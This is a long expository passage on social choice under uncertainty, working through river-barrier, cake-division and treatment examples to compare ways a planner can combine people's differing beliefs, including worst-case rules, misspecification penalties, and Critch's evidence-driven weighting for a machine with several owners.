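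The planner may use only models in the hull, but she does not have to use all of them. She may choose a single probability or keep the whole hull, as in the belief-neutral test. Pivato and Tchouante's dichotomous condition sets the same limit. As with single beliefs, the limit is more reasonable once people have shared their evidence.

On the hull from 0.1 to 0.9, the barrier's total ranges from −1.2 to 5.2, so the planner has no clear preference between building it and doing nothing. She can still reject the channel, because it loses 2 under every model.

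To find the policies that remain, she can check which policy has the highest expected total at each probability strictly inside her range. Danan and colleagues prove that no available policy is clearly better than one that has the highest total at one of these probabilities. Doing nothing has the highest total below 0.25 and the barrier has the highest above it, so both remain.

This method can miss a policy if the planner has only a few to choose from. Suppose a low barrier would be worth 2 in a wet decade and −1 in a dry one. It never comes first, yet neither doing nothing nor building the full barrier is clearly better. But if the planner is willing to choose at random, she can reject the low barrier, because a one-third chance of building the full barrier is also worth 2 in a wet decade and loses only about 0.67 in a dry one.

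### Worst cases and best cases

If several policies remain, the planner needs another rule to choose between them. The most cautious is the *worst-case rule*, which economists call maxmin expected utility. The planner scores each policy by its lowest expected utility under any model in the set, then picks the highest-scoring policy.

Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, study a planner who follows this rule while each person has a single belief of their own. They show that two Pareto-type conditions hold exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted average of people's utilities and her set of beliefs contains only weighted averages of theirs. She therefore accepts any probability that everyone agrees on, and where they disagree, she considers only probabilities within the range of theirs.

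With the original beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, the barrier's expected total ranges from −0.4 to 4.4. If the planner keeps the whole range, she does nothing under the worst-case rule. But under the theorem she may also use a smaller set, such as 0.4 to 0.6. The worst case is then a gain of 1.2, so she builds the barrier. The decision therefore depends on whether she may leave out Ben's forecast. Alon and Gayer also consider a planner who may not rule out any individual's belief.

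A less cautious planner can combine the worst case with the best case, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed. If she gives the worst case a weight of *w*, she scores policy *f* at

V(f) = w · min_p E_p[u_0(f)] + (1 − w) · max_p E_p[u_0(f)],

where *p* ranges over the models in her set. With the original beliefs, the barrier scores −0.4w + 4.4(1 − w) = 4.4 − 4.8w. She builds it unless *w* is above about 0.92.

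| Planner's models | Barrier's expected total | Worst-case rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 (overlap of the new ranges) | 1.2 to 2 | Build | Build at any weight |
| 0.1 to 0.9 (hull of the new ranges) | −1.2 to 5.2 | Do nothing | Build if *w* is below about 0.81 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 (hull of the original beliefs) | −0.4 to 4.4 | Do nothing | Build if *w* is below about 0.92 |

Danan and colleagues also let *w* vary from policy to policy. They show that almost any complete and consistent ranking that respects the planner's clear preferences can then be written this way. Even a planner who uses a single probability fits the formula. If hers is 0.6, the barrier scores 2.8, which corresponds to a weight of one-third on its worst case. A reservoir worth 6 in a dry decade and −2 in a wet one would score 1.2, which corresponds to a weight of two-thirds. The formula therefore describes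 how cautious a planner is about each policy without determining how cautious she should be.

### Problems with caution

The worst-case rule ignores how many people hold each belief. If 99 farmers gave a wet decade a probability of 0.8 and only Ben gave it 0.2, the average belief would be 0.794, but the barrier's worst case would still be a loss and the planner would do nothing. The planner therefore has good reason to consider the evidence behind an extreme forecast before including it in the set.

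Losses that the planner cannot prevent can also change her decision. Suppose a wet decade also brings a crop disease that lowers each farmer's utility by 2, whichever policy she chooses. With probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, doing nothing now has a worst case of −3.2, and the barrier has a worst case of −1.2. The planner now builds the barrier, although it does not affect the disease and adds the same utility in each state as before. If she used any single probability, the disease would lower both policies' scores equally and would not change her choice.

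Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, find that caution can also conflict with treating people equally. In their main example, a planner has to protect three buildings from an earthquake. She can make two completely safe and leave the third certain to collapse, or give each building a two-thirds chance of surviving. The expected number of collapses is one in both cases. But if she treats the buildings equally, the actual number depends on how the collapses are related, which she does not know. Perhaps exactly one building will collapse, or perhaps there is a one-third chance of losing all three. If losing all three would be especially terrible, the worst-case rule leads her to abandon one building.

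They prove that in this model a more equal division of resources always increases uncertainty about the total loss. The conflict is less serious for a planner who adds up utilities. If each household cares only about its own building and all the losses are equally bad, the expected total is the same under every model, so the worst-case rule gives her no reason to prefer the unequal plan. The conflict returns if losing several buildings at once does extra harm, for example by leaving the town without shelter.

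### When the people are cautious too

So far, only the planner has followed a cautious rule. If the farmers also follow one, their shared preferences can mislead her even when they have the same belief set.

Suppose both farmers consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible and judge policies by the worst case. The planner offers them a choice between the channel and a lottery in which a coin toss, rather than the weather, decides which of the channel's two outcomes occurs. The lottery also lowers each farmer's payoff by 0.5.

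| Policy | Ana's worst case | Ben's worst case | Total, whatever the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2 |
| Costly lottery | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

Both farmers prefer the lottery because it makes Ana less vulnerable to drought and Ben less vulnerable to rain. But it lowers their total utility in every state, so a planner who adds up utilities with equal weights has to overrule them. In *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) use the term *spurious hedging* for cases like this, where both people want protection but against opposite events.

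The same paper illustrates the problem with a country whose fish will die out if the sea warms by 3°C or more. A defence system would protect the fish, but would reduce the catch if the sea warmed by less. The companies that would build the system and the fishing industry both think warming will be between 2°C and 4°C, and both support the system. The fishing industry supports it because the industry focuses on the worst case. But if a neighbouring country promised to share its safe waters after severe warming, the fishing industry would no longer want the system. Its support depends on what other protection it has, as well as on its tastes and beliefs.

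Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and Aggregation of Preferences under Uncertainty*, prove that this conflict is general. If tastes are diverse and everyone, including the planner, judges by the worst case, she can respect all unanimous preferences only by copying one person, unless each person she counts has a single belief. This holds even if they all have the same belief set. In the river example, the farmers' worst-case scores for the channel add up to −5.6, although their total utility can never be below −2, because Ana's score uses a probability of 0.2 and Ben's uses 0.8, which cannot both be right.

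The mixed rule does not avoid the problem either. Pivato and Tchouante report a result by the economist Takashi Hayashi that the full Pareto principle leads to a dictator if everyone uses the worst-case rule or everyone uses the mixed rule, even when they share the same beliefs. Zuber (2015) considers a much wider class of rules in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* and finds that if tastes are diverse, a planner can satisfy the strong Pareto principle only when everyone maximises expected utility with the same probabilities.

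Gajdos and colleagues examine several ways around this problem. Allowing utilities to depend on the state does not help here, though it does when people have different single beliefs. Aggregation is possible if everyone has the same tastes, or if the planner adds up people's worst-case scores. In the second case, however, she prefers the costly lottery, at −3, to the channel, at −5.6, even though the lottery gives a lower total in both kinds of weather. A planner who uses the ex ante sum can make a similar choice.

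A better solution applies the Pareto principle only to clear preferences. Neither farmer clearly prefers the lottery to the channel. At a probability of 0.8, for example, Ana expects 0.8 from the channel and −1.5 from the lottery. The planner may therefore reject the lottery without breaking the principle. Danan and colleagues show that the overlap and hull theorems still hold when people differ in caution, because caution does not affect which preferences are clear.

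The planner still has to decide how cautious to be. Pivato and Tchouante regard this as a question of prudence, separate from both the ethics and the evidence. That seems right, because Ben's reluctance to take risks is not evidence about the weather, though it may be a good reason to avoid policies that expose him to risk.

### Respecting shared doubts

The principles so far require the planner to act on judgements that people have made. But people may also all withhold the same judgement. If Ana clearly prefers the barrier to doing nothing and Ben cannot decide, the ordinary Pareto principle gives no guidance, yet neither farmer would say that doing nothing is clearly at least as good as the barrier.

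*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, by Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura, proposes a *dual Pareto principle* for such cases. If nobody finds *f* clearly at least as good as *g*, the planner must not either. This is the ordinary principle for strict preferences when everyone has a single belief, but it is much more demanding when people have belief sets.

The channel example shows why. Suppose again that both farmers consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. Ana would gain 0.8 from the channel if the probability were 0.8, and Ben would gain 0.8 if it were 0.2, so neither finds doing nothing clearly at least as good as the channel. By the dual principle, the planner must not find it so either. But if she gives the farmers equal weight, the channel loses 2 under every model she could use, so she must find doing nothing clearly better.

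This is spurious unanimity again. The farmers have identical belief sets, but each has a different model in mind when declining to rule out the channel. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if tastes are diverse, the planner can satisfy the dual principle in only two ways. She can count only people who all hold the same single model, or she can use one person's utilities and ignore everyone else's, making that person a dictator in tastes.

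The principle also makes her belief set larger. Suppose she counts Ben's interests, and two policies differ almost entirely in their effects on him. If Ben doubts that the first is at least as good, and everyone else slightly prefers the second, she must share his doubt. Her set must therefore include every model in his. The ordinary Pareto principle instead requires her set to lie inside his. If she accepts both principles and counts the interests of somebody with more than one model, she must copy that person's belief set as well as their tastes.

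The weaker version applies only when everyone has the same tastes about the possible results. It leads only to the earlier requirement, not to a dictator: if we take one model from each person's set, the planner's set must include a weighted average of them.

Ana's range is 0.4 to 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1 to 0.5, so we could take any probability from 0.4 to 0.5 from both farmers, and the planner's set must include all of these. Including them is also enough, because any other pair of models, one from each farmer, has part of this range between them. Under the full Pareto principle, the planner may use only models in this overlap. Under the weaker dual principle, she must use all the models in the overlap and may add others. If she also accepts the ordinary principle for shared tastes, her set can extend no further than the hull, from 0.1 to 0.9.

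The two conditions together prevent a mistake that the hull theorem allows. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians would each gain 30 from a reform in one state and lose 70 in the other, so the reform is worthwhile only if the first state's probability is at least 0.7. One politician puts that probability at 0.6 to 0.8 and the other at 0.2 to 0.3, so neither finds the reform clearly at least as good as the status quo. Under the hull theorem, a planner could use 0.8 alone and approve the reform without any doubt. The weaker dual principle requires her set of models to include one that puts the probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and the reform is worse than the status quo under any such model.

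A planner with a single probability, such as 0.5, can satisfy the weaker principle in that example, but not on the river, where the farmers' ranges overlap. Suppose a project that both farmers value equally is worthwhile only if the probability of a wet decade is above 0.45. Neither farmer can clearly rank the project against doing nothing. The planner must then be undecided too, which is impossible with a single probability. Kurata and Nakamura therefore suggest separating the choice of a belief set from the choice between policies. The planner can respect people's doubts when she forms her set, then use a worst-case or mixed rule to choose a policy.

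People may also be unsure of their tastes. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies people who agree on all the probabilities but each consider several utility functions. Suppose both farmers give a wet decade a probability of 0.6. Ana cannot decide whether the channel's outcome in a dry decade is worth −4 or −2 to her, and Ben cannot decide whether its outcome in a wet decade is worth −4 or −1 to him. The channel is then worth −0.4 or 0.4 to Ana, and −1.6 or 0.2 to Ben.

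In this setting, the planner can satisfy the full dual principle without a dictator. She must keep at least one weighted sum of every combination of people's utility functions. One combination gives Ana 0.4 and Ben 0.2, so the channel is worth digging under at least one of the planner's own utility functions. She therefore cannot keep only the farmers' gloomier utilities and declare doing nothing clearly better.

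The principle causes less trouble here because a weighted sum of two utility functions is itself a utility function. When beliefs differ, the planner would have to multiply each person's probabilities by that person's utilities, then add Ana's results to Ben's. In general, no single belief and utility function can reproduce that sum.

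## Selecting a model when every model may be wrong

The cautious rules in the previous section look for the worst case only among models that somebody finds plausible. But Ana may have estimated her 0.8 from rainfall records that end before the climate began to change, and Ben may have made the same mistake with other records. The true probability could then lie outside both farmers' ranges. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary uncertainty about models, in which the planner trusts that the right model is in her set but does not know which one it is.

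If the planner treated every possible model as equally plausible, the worst case for the barrier would be certain drought, and she would never build anything that could lose money. The statistician George Box, who held that all models are wrong, warned against worrying "about mice when there are tigers abroad". *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) quotes this warning and proposes a way to follow it. The planner considers every model, but takes a model less seriously the further it is from the ones she has reasons for.

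### A penalty for implausible models

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a model *structured* if it has some scientific or other substantive motivation. All other probability distributions are *unstructured*. Nobody proposes them as theories of the weather, and the planner uses them only to see how much she would lose if the structured models were somewhat wrong. If *Q* is her set of structured models, she scores policy *f* at

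V(f) = min_p { E_p[u_0(f)] + λ · min_{q in Q} R(p‖q) },

where *p* ranges over all models and λ is a positive number. R is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far *p* is from *q*:

R(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) · log[p(s)/q(s)].

Relative entropy, R, uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two models are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. If *p* gives a wet decade probability 0.5 and *q* gives it 0.8, R is 0.22, but swapping the two probabilities makes it 0.19. R is infinite if *p* gives positive probability to a state that *q* rules out.

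One can think of the formula as a game between the planner and an imaginary opponent. The planner chooses a policy, and the opponent then picks the model that makes it look worst, but incurs a penalty for departing from the structured models. Suppose the only structured model is Ana's and λ is 2. The table shows some of the opponent's options when the planner has chosen the barrier, whose total is 6 in a wet decade and −2 in a dry one.

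| Opponent's probability of a wet decade | Barrier's expected total | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.66 | 1.26 |
| 0.07 | −1.44 | 2.52 | 1.08 |
| 0 | −2 | 3.22 | 1.22 |

The opponent does best at about 0.07, so the barrier scores 1.08. Going to zero would lower the expected total further, but it would raise the penalty by more.

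### How λ sets the planner's caution

With a single structured model *q*, the planner doesn't have to search for the opponent's choice, because the minimum has a simple formula:

V_q(f) = −λ log E_q[exp(−u_0(f)/λ)].

For the barrier under Ana's model, this is −2 log(0.8e⁻³ + 0.2e) = 1.08, as in the table. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced this one-model version in 2001. A high λ heavily penalizes the opponent for departing from *q*, so the planner behaves as if she trusted the model, while a low λ makes her very cautious.

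| λ | Barrier's score at 0.8 | Barrier's score at 0.5 | She builds if the model's probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 4.4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3.81 | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.08 | −0.65 | 0.64 |
| 1 | −0.39 | −1.31 | 0.86 |

As λ approaches zero, the barrier's score falls to −2, its worst result, whatever the model. The axioms do not determine which value to use. The planner can judge a value by asking whether she wants to guard against the model that the opponent picks. At λ = 2, the opponent changes Ana's 0.8 to 0.07, which reflects a great deal of distrust. If the planner finds 0.07 absurd as a forecast for this river, she should choose a higher λ.

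She also has to choose λ in the same units as the utilities. If she averaged the farmers' utilities instead of adding them, the barrier would be worth 3 or −1, and her ranking of policies by expected utility would not change. But with a model of 0.5 and λ still at 2, the barrier would score 0.13 instead of −0.65, and she would build it. She would have to halve λ as well to keep her decisions the same.

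For a single model, the formula gives the same ranking as ordinary expected utility with −exp(−u/λ) in place of *u*, which is the utility function of someone who dislikes risk. Unlike such a person, the planner is cautious only about the weather. If a machine with known odds of 80 to 20 produced the barrier's two results, she would value them at 4.4, because she has no doubts about the machine's odds.

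As with the worst-case rule, losses that the planner can't prevent can change her decision. Suppose a wet decade brings the crop disease from the previous section, which makes each farmer lose 2. With a model of 0.5 and λ = 2, doing nothing then scores −2.87 and building the barrier scores −0.87, so she builds it. Without the disease, she would have done nothing.

### When several models are plausible

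If both farmers' forecasts count as structured models, the planner can first compare policies under each one. The barrier scores 1.08 under Ana's model and −1.56 under Ben's, while doing nothing scores zero under both. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call one policy safely better than another only if it scores at least as high under every structured model, so neither policy is safely better here. To get a complete ranking, they have the planner judge each policy by its lowest score. She does nothing, because zero is higher than the barrier's −1.56. If λ is infinite, this ranking is the ordinary worst-case rule.

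Mudekereza proves that, with relative entropy, including mixtures of the farmers' models as well makes no difference. The average of an exponential under a mixture of two models lies between its averages under the two models, so the mixture can't score lower than both of them. The barrier's score is therefore −1.56 whether the planner uses only 0.2 and 0.8 or the whole range between them.

### Choosing the beliefs that promise most

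The planner doesn't have to use the whole range. By the hull theorem of Danan and colleagues, she may use any part of it, and Mudekereza asks which part a planner who worries about misspecification should choose. The proposed rule is to compare sets of models by the welfare she could attain with each:

choose *Q* within the hull to maximise max_f V(f | Q).

For every candidate set, she works out her best policy and its score, then keeps the set with the highest score. The channel's total is −2 in both kinds of weather, so it scores −2 under any model and never affects her choice.

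| Models the planner uses | Barrier | Do nothing | Best attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's, 0.8 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |
| The average, 0.5 | −0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's, 0.2 | −1.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything from 0.2 to 0.8 | −1.56 | 0 | 0 |

The planner selects Ana's model and builds the barrier. Mudekereza proves that the planner always adds up everyone's utilities but relies on one person's model for beliefs, which makes that person, here Ana, a dictator in beliefs.

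Removing models from a set can't lower any policy's score, because the opponent then has fewer models to stay close to. The planner therefore loses nothing by cutting the set down to a single model.

Second, that model never has to be an average. Any policy's score under a mixture of Ana's and Ben's models is at most a weighted average of its scores under the two models. This is because the average of the exponential changes in a straight line as the planner moves from one model to the other, and minus the logarithm of a straight line curves upwards. The barrier, for example, scores 1.08 and −1.56 under the farmers' models, which average −0.24, but it scores −0.65 under the mixture. The best policy under the mixture therefore does at least as well under one of the farmers' own models, and the best policy under that farmer's model may do better still. This makes the best achievable score a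 *quasi-convex* function of the model, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the range, where the model is one person's own beliefs.

### Is this a reasonable way to choose?

This result depends very little on the planner's fear of misspecification. Suppose λ is infinite, so that she fully trusts whichever model she selects. Her best attainable total is then 4.4 under Ana's model, 2 under the average and zero under Ben's, so she still selects Ana's. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so its maximum is also at a corner. She stops averaging because she chooses beliefs according to the welfare attainable under them.

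This is odd behavior for a cautious planner, because she chooses the most favorable model and then assumes that an opponent will distort it against her. With the farmers' wider ranges from the previous section, 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, she would use 0.9, the most optimistic figure either farmer considers possible. If a contractor joined the group and gave a wet decade a probability of 0.99, the barrier's score would rise to 5.14 and she would adopt the contractor's forecast.

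The planner's view of the weather would also depend on what she could build. Suppose an engineer proposes a reservoir worth 7 in a dry decade and −2 in a wet one, and she can afford only one project. The reservoir scores 1.13 under Ben's model, slightly more than the barrier scores under Ana's. The planner would then switch from Ana's 0.8 to Ben's 0.2 without any new evidence about rain.

The result also has a gap, since the rule may not select any model. In the first version of the paper, the planner maximises over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One such policy gives both farmers the barrier's wet-decade result whatever the weather. It would be worth 6 under every model, for any λ, and no policy could do better, so all models and all sets of models tie. If utilities have no upper limit, maximum welfare is infinite under every model and they tie again. The rule can rank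 one model above another only if the planner has a limited list of policies, as she does on the river. Even then there may be ties. Without the barrier, doing nothing would be best under every model, and she could keep the average.

Mudekereza revised the paper in February 2026 under the title *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*. The revision presents the impossibility as holding "under several desiderata" and applies it to a planner who prioritizes robustness. The planner still adopts one person's belief instead of combining several. The objections above also apply to this version, to the extent that its planner selects beliefs by the welfare expected under them.

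Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, whose work includes an axiom called *model hybridization aversion*, give a better reason for refusing to average. They argue that a mixture of two structured models is never as well motivated as either of them. Ana's 0.8 might follow from a theory about ocean temperatures and Ben's 0.2 from a theory about drought cycles, but no theory of the river implies 0.5. This is a good reason not to present 0.5 as a discovery about the river, but a weaker reason not to act on it. A planner who has no idea which theory is right can use 0.5 to describe her own uncertainty without believing in a third theory halfway between them.

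Relying on one person's model can also leave the planner unprotected against states that the model rules out. In the silt example, Ana gives a wet decade without silt a probability of zero. Any model that allows this state has infinite relative entropy with respect to Ana's, so if the planner keeps only Ana's model, no value of λ will make the planner guard against it. Ben gives the state a probability of 0.1, so keeping his model too would have protected her. The criterion guards against wrong probabilities only for states that at least one of her structured models allows.

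### An escape through overlapping beliefs

Mudekereza avoids the impossibility by using the overlap theorem from the previous section. It applies when tastes are diverse, and under it the planner may use only models that everyone she takes into account finds plausible. Whether this leads to an average depends on the shape of people's belief sets.

Suppose each person has a reference model q_i and also takes seriously any model that is close enough to it. The *entropy ball* around q_i with radius η_i contains every model *q* for which

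R(q_i‖q) ≤ η_i.

A small radius means the person is confident in the reference model. In this example, Ana's reference model is at 0.8, Ben's is at 0.2, and both farmers have the same radius.

- If the radius is 0.15, the balls don't overlap, and the planner has to ignore one of the farmers.
- If it is 0.193, Ana's ball runs from 0.5 to about 0.96 and Ben's from about 0.04 to 0.5. They meet only at 0.5, so the planner must use 0.5.
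- If it is 0.25, the balls overlap from about 0.456 to 0.544.

Mudekereza shows that when the balls meet at a single point, that point is a weighted average of the reference models. The same holds for a wider family of sets called Bregman balls. If the meeting point were not an average, the nearest average would be strictly closer to everyone's reference model, so it would lie inside all the balls, and they would share more than one point. This result is not very informative with two states, because every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is a weighted average of the two reference models, but with three or more states it rules out most models.

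The balls have to touch exactly, and nothing about the river makes that likely. The average does not help the barrier either, since the barrier scores −0.65 at 0.5 when λ is 2.

If the balls share more than a point and the planner must use the whole overlap, her criterion selects a different model for each policy. With radii of 0.25, she evaluates the barrier using a 0.456 probability of rain, since low probabilities are bad for it, and the reservoir using 0.544. Mudekereza calls such beliefs *policy-contingent* and attributes the conflict between robustness and averaging to their dependence on the policy. The planner would find it awkward to explain at a public hearing why she used a different probability of rain for each policy. But she gets both probabilities by applying the same rule to the same range, and any planner who uses the worst-case rule has the same difficulty.

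### Should surer people count for more?

Mudekereza notes that earlier frameworks, including one in a 2024 paper by the economist Dong-Xuan, let the planner choose any weights when she averages beliefs. With touching balls, people's confidence determines the weights. Suppose the two farmers keep the same best estimates, but Ana becomes surer of hers, so her radius falls to 0.054, and Ben becomes less sure, so his radius rises to 0.426. Their balls now meet at 0.65, the average that gives Ana's forecast a weight of three-quarters. The barrier's score rises from −0.65 to 0.03, so the planner narrowly decides to build it.

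Mudekereza regards this as respecting people's confidence in their own models. That makes sense if Ana is confident because she has more evidence. But the planner adopted this criterion because she feared that people's beliefs were distorted, and overconfidence is one of the most common distortions. An overconfident person's ball is too small, so that person gets too much weight. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their certainty if they knew how the planner would use it.

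### Deciding how many people to treat

One of Mudekereza's applications is *treatment choice*, in which a public authority decides what share of a population should receive a treatment. Suppose treating everyone would be worth 2 if the treatment works and −1 if it turns out to be harmful, and treating a smaller share scales both figures down. If the probability of harm is *h*, the best share is

(λ/3) · log[2(1 − h)/h],

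or the nearest possible share if this is below 0 or above 1. At that share, the opponent's distorted probability of harm is exactly two-thirds, which is where the possible gains and losses balance.

When *h* is 0.5, treating everyone has an expected value of 0.5, and a planner who trusted the model would do it. The cautious planner treats 46 percent of people at λ = 2 and only 23 percent at λ = 1. Mudekereza describes this as a preference for diversification. Each additional person treated makes the planner more vulnerable to an error in the model, so she stops partway. She can't compromise like this with the barrier unless she can build it lower.

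The result in this example also depends heavily on how the planner selects her model. Suppose two experts put the probability of harm at 0.2 and 0.8. If she averages the two and applies the criterion with λ = 2, she treats 46 percent of people. If she instead selects the model with the highest attainable welfare, she adopts the optimist's, because attainable welfare is 0.94 under that model, compared with 0.11 under the average and zero under the pessimist's. She then treats everybody, even though the rule is supposed to protect people from mistaken beliefs.

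### Averaging the scores instead of the models

The planner can take both farmers' models seriously without mixing them into one. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies a decision maker who has several structured models and a probability for each of them being the best one. This person calculates a cautious score under each model, then averages the scores. If the planner gives farmer *i*'s model a weight of v_i, the barrier and every other policy get a score of

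Σ_i v_i · (−λ log E_{p_i}[exp(−u_0(f)/λ)]).

Lanzani writes 1/λ where this formula has λ, so a higher λ in Lanzani's notation means more concern. With equal weights and λ = 2 in this formula, the barrier scores (1.08 − 1.56)/2 = −0.24, compared with −0.65 when the models were averaged first.

| How the planner scores the barrier | Score | She builds if Ana's weight is above |
|---|---|---|
| Average the models and trust the result | 2 | 0.08 |
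| Cautious score for each model, then average | −0.24 | 0.59 |
| Average the models, then take the cautious score | −0.65 | 0.74 |
| Lowest cautious score under either model | −1.56 | Weights not used |

The two middle rows differ in what the opponent can distort. Under Lanzani's criterion, the opponent can distort Ana's and Ben's models but not their weights. When the planner averages the models first, the opponent can in effect also shift weight between them, subject to a penalty, and would cut Ana's weight from 0.5 to 0.21. Lanzani's criterion therefore suits a planner who is satisfied with the weights she has given the two farmers but doubts that either farmer's model of the river is quite right. If she also doubts the weights, she has some reason to average the models first.

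Lanzani also proposes a way to set λ. The decision maker faces the same kind of choice many times, and worries less about misspecification when the models explain past results well and more when they don't. If none of the models is right, the long-run result depends on how strictly the decision maker judges them. One who is too lenient ends up trusting the closest available model and maximising ordinary expected utility, while one who is too demanding treats a few early misses as proof of failure and ends up following a worst-case rule. A statistically sophisticated decision maker falls between the two, and their concern settles at a moderate level if their behaviour settles.

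Lanzani defends the middle course, the statistically sophisticated response, by showing that only it meets two requirements. If the models are wrong, the person should still get at least the payoff that a worst-case rule could guarantee. If one of the models is right, the person should eventually do as well as someone who had known it from the start. Ordinary expected utility does not meet both requirements, and neither does a cautious criterion with a fixed λ. This counts against keeping λ fixed, at least for a planner who will make many similar decisions.

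Such a planner may keep switching between policies. Lanzani describes a central bank that follows a conservative policy whose effects its models predict well. The bank becomes less worried that its models are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. The models predict the effects of that policy badly, so the bank returns to the conservative one, and the cycle repeats. A planner on the river might similarly grow confident during years of modest projects and then find that her models are little help in predicting the effects of a large one.

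There is some evidence that people discount models they don't fully trust. Lanzani cites a study by the economists Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky on complicated tax schedules, in which about 40 percent of people had beliefs that fitted a simple straight-line version of the schedule, but 20 percent fewer acted on it. Lanzani's theory predicts such a gap, since people who suspect that their model is too simple rely on it less. This suggests that Ana's choices may be more cautious than her forecast of 0.8 implies, but it doesn't show that a planner should also discount models it doesn't fully trust.

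## Changing people's weights as evidence arrives

A planner who manages the river for decades will keep receiving evidence, and can decide at the start how to respond to it. The same is true of a machine that several people build or buy together. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers a couple who share a household robot, and two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system. If the parties can't agree on how the machine should treat each of them, they may get separate machines instead, which for nations could mean an arms race.

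A policy now assigns an action to every possible series of observations. Critch asks which of these policies are Pareto optimal at the start, when each owner judges by their own beliefs. Such a policy has two features. The machine uses each owner's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that owner. It also changes the owners' weights over time:

weight of owner *i* after observations *o* ∝ w_i · p_i(o),

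where w_i is the owner's initial weight and p_i(o) is the probability that the owner gave to those observations in advance. Owners who predicted the observations well gain influence over what the machine does next.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) proves the same result and adds an experiment. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell think the result also matters for contracts, treaties and joint ventures.

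### Why the weights have to move

The proof has three steps, which two owners are enough to show.

1. Plot each policy as a point, with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. The machine can pick between policies by lot at the start, so the points form a shape with no dents. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the outer edge, where a straight line touches the shape. The slope of that line gives two weights, and the policy maximises w_A · E_A[u_A] + w_B · E_B[u_B]. This is the ex ante sum.

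2. Split each owner's expected utility according to what the machine might observe: E_i[u_i] = Σ_o p_i(o) · E_i[u_i | o].

3. What the machine does after one observation affects only the term for that observation. So after observing *o*, it must choose the action that maximises

w_A · p_A(o) · E_A[u_A | o] + w_B · p_B(o) · E_B[u_B | o].

The same argument applies after every later observation. If the machine's actions affect what it observes, p_i(o) is the probability given those actions. If the owners share a belief, p_A(o) and p_B(o) are always equal, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's.

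In the river example, suppose again that the weather service's forecasts are right with probability 0.8 in either state. Ana expects a forecast of "wet" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and Ben expects one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In the table, the weights start equal and the forecasts' errors are assumed to be independent.

| Forecasts so far | Probability Ana gave them | Probability Ben gave them | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
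|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wet | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Wet, wet | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Wet, dry | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dry | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Ana's weight never rises above 0.8, however many forecasts of rain arrive, because she gave a wet decade four times the probability that Ben did and the farmers disagree about nothing else. The ex ante sum also weights Ana and Ben four to one in a wet decade, so the machine is applying that sum gradually, as evidence arrives about whether the decade is wet or dry.

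### The policy as a bet

Suppose the machine has one prize to give away. It could toss a coin, or it could give the prize to Ana after a forecast of "wet" and to Ben after a forecast of "dry". Ana and Ben each think they have a 68 percent chance of getting the prize under the second plan, so both prefer it to the coin.

The evidence doesn't have to matter to anyone for its own sake. Critch and Russell compare the situation to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The birth year is useless to both bettors, but the person holding the money needs to know it to pay the winner.

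Critch's main example is a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 if the robot always cuts the cake in half.

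No robot with fixed weights can match this. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is 1 − *w*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*w* and splitting it scores 20*w* + 20(1 − *w*), which is always 20. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot therefore gives it all to Alice if *w* is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if *w* is below 1/3, and splits it in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these options and could let the colour decide, but one owner would still expect 20 at most. With weights that shift, Alice's becomes 0.9 once the cake looks red, so giving her everything scores 27 and a split scores 20.

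### A machine with two owners

Desai and colleagues tested the theorem in FrozenLake, a simple computer environment where a machine moves around a grid. The grid had two kinds of goal, one for each owner. The first owner believed every move would succeed, while the second believed the ice was slippery and each move had a 0.2 probability of sending the machine to a neighbouring square it had not chosen. The machine followed a policy the researchers had computed in advance, using 331 possible divisions of weight between the owners.

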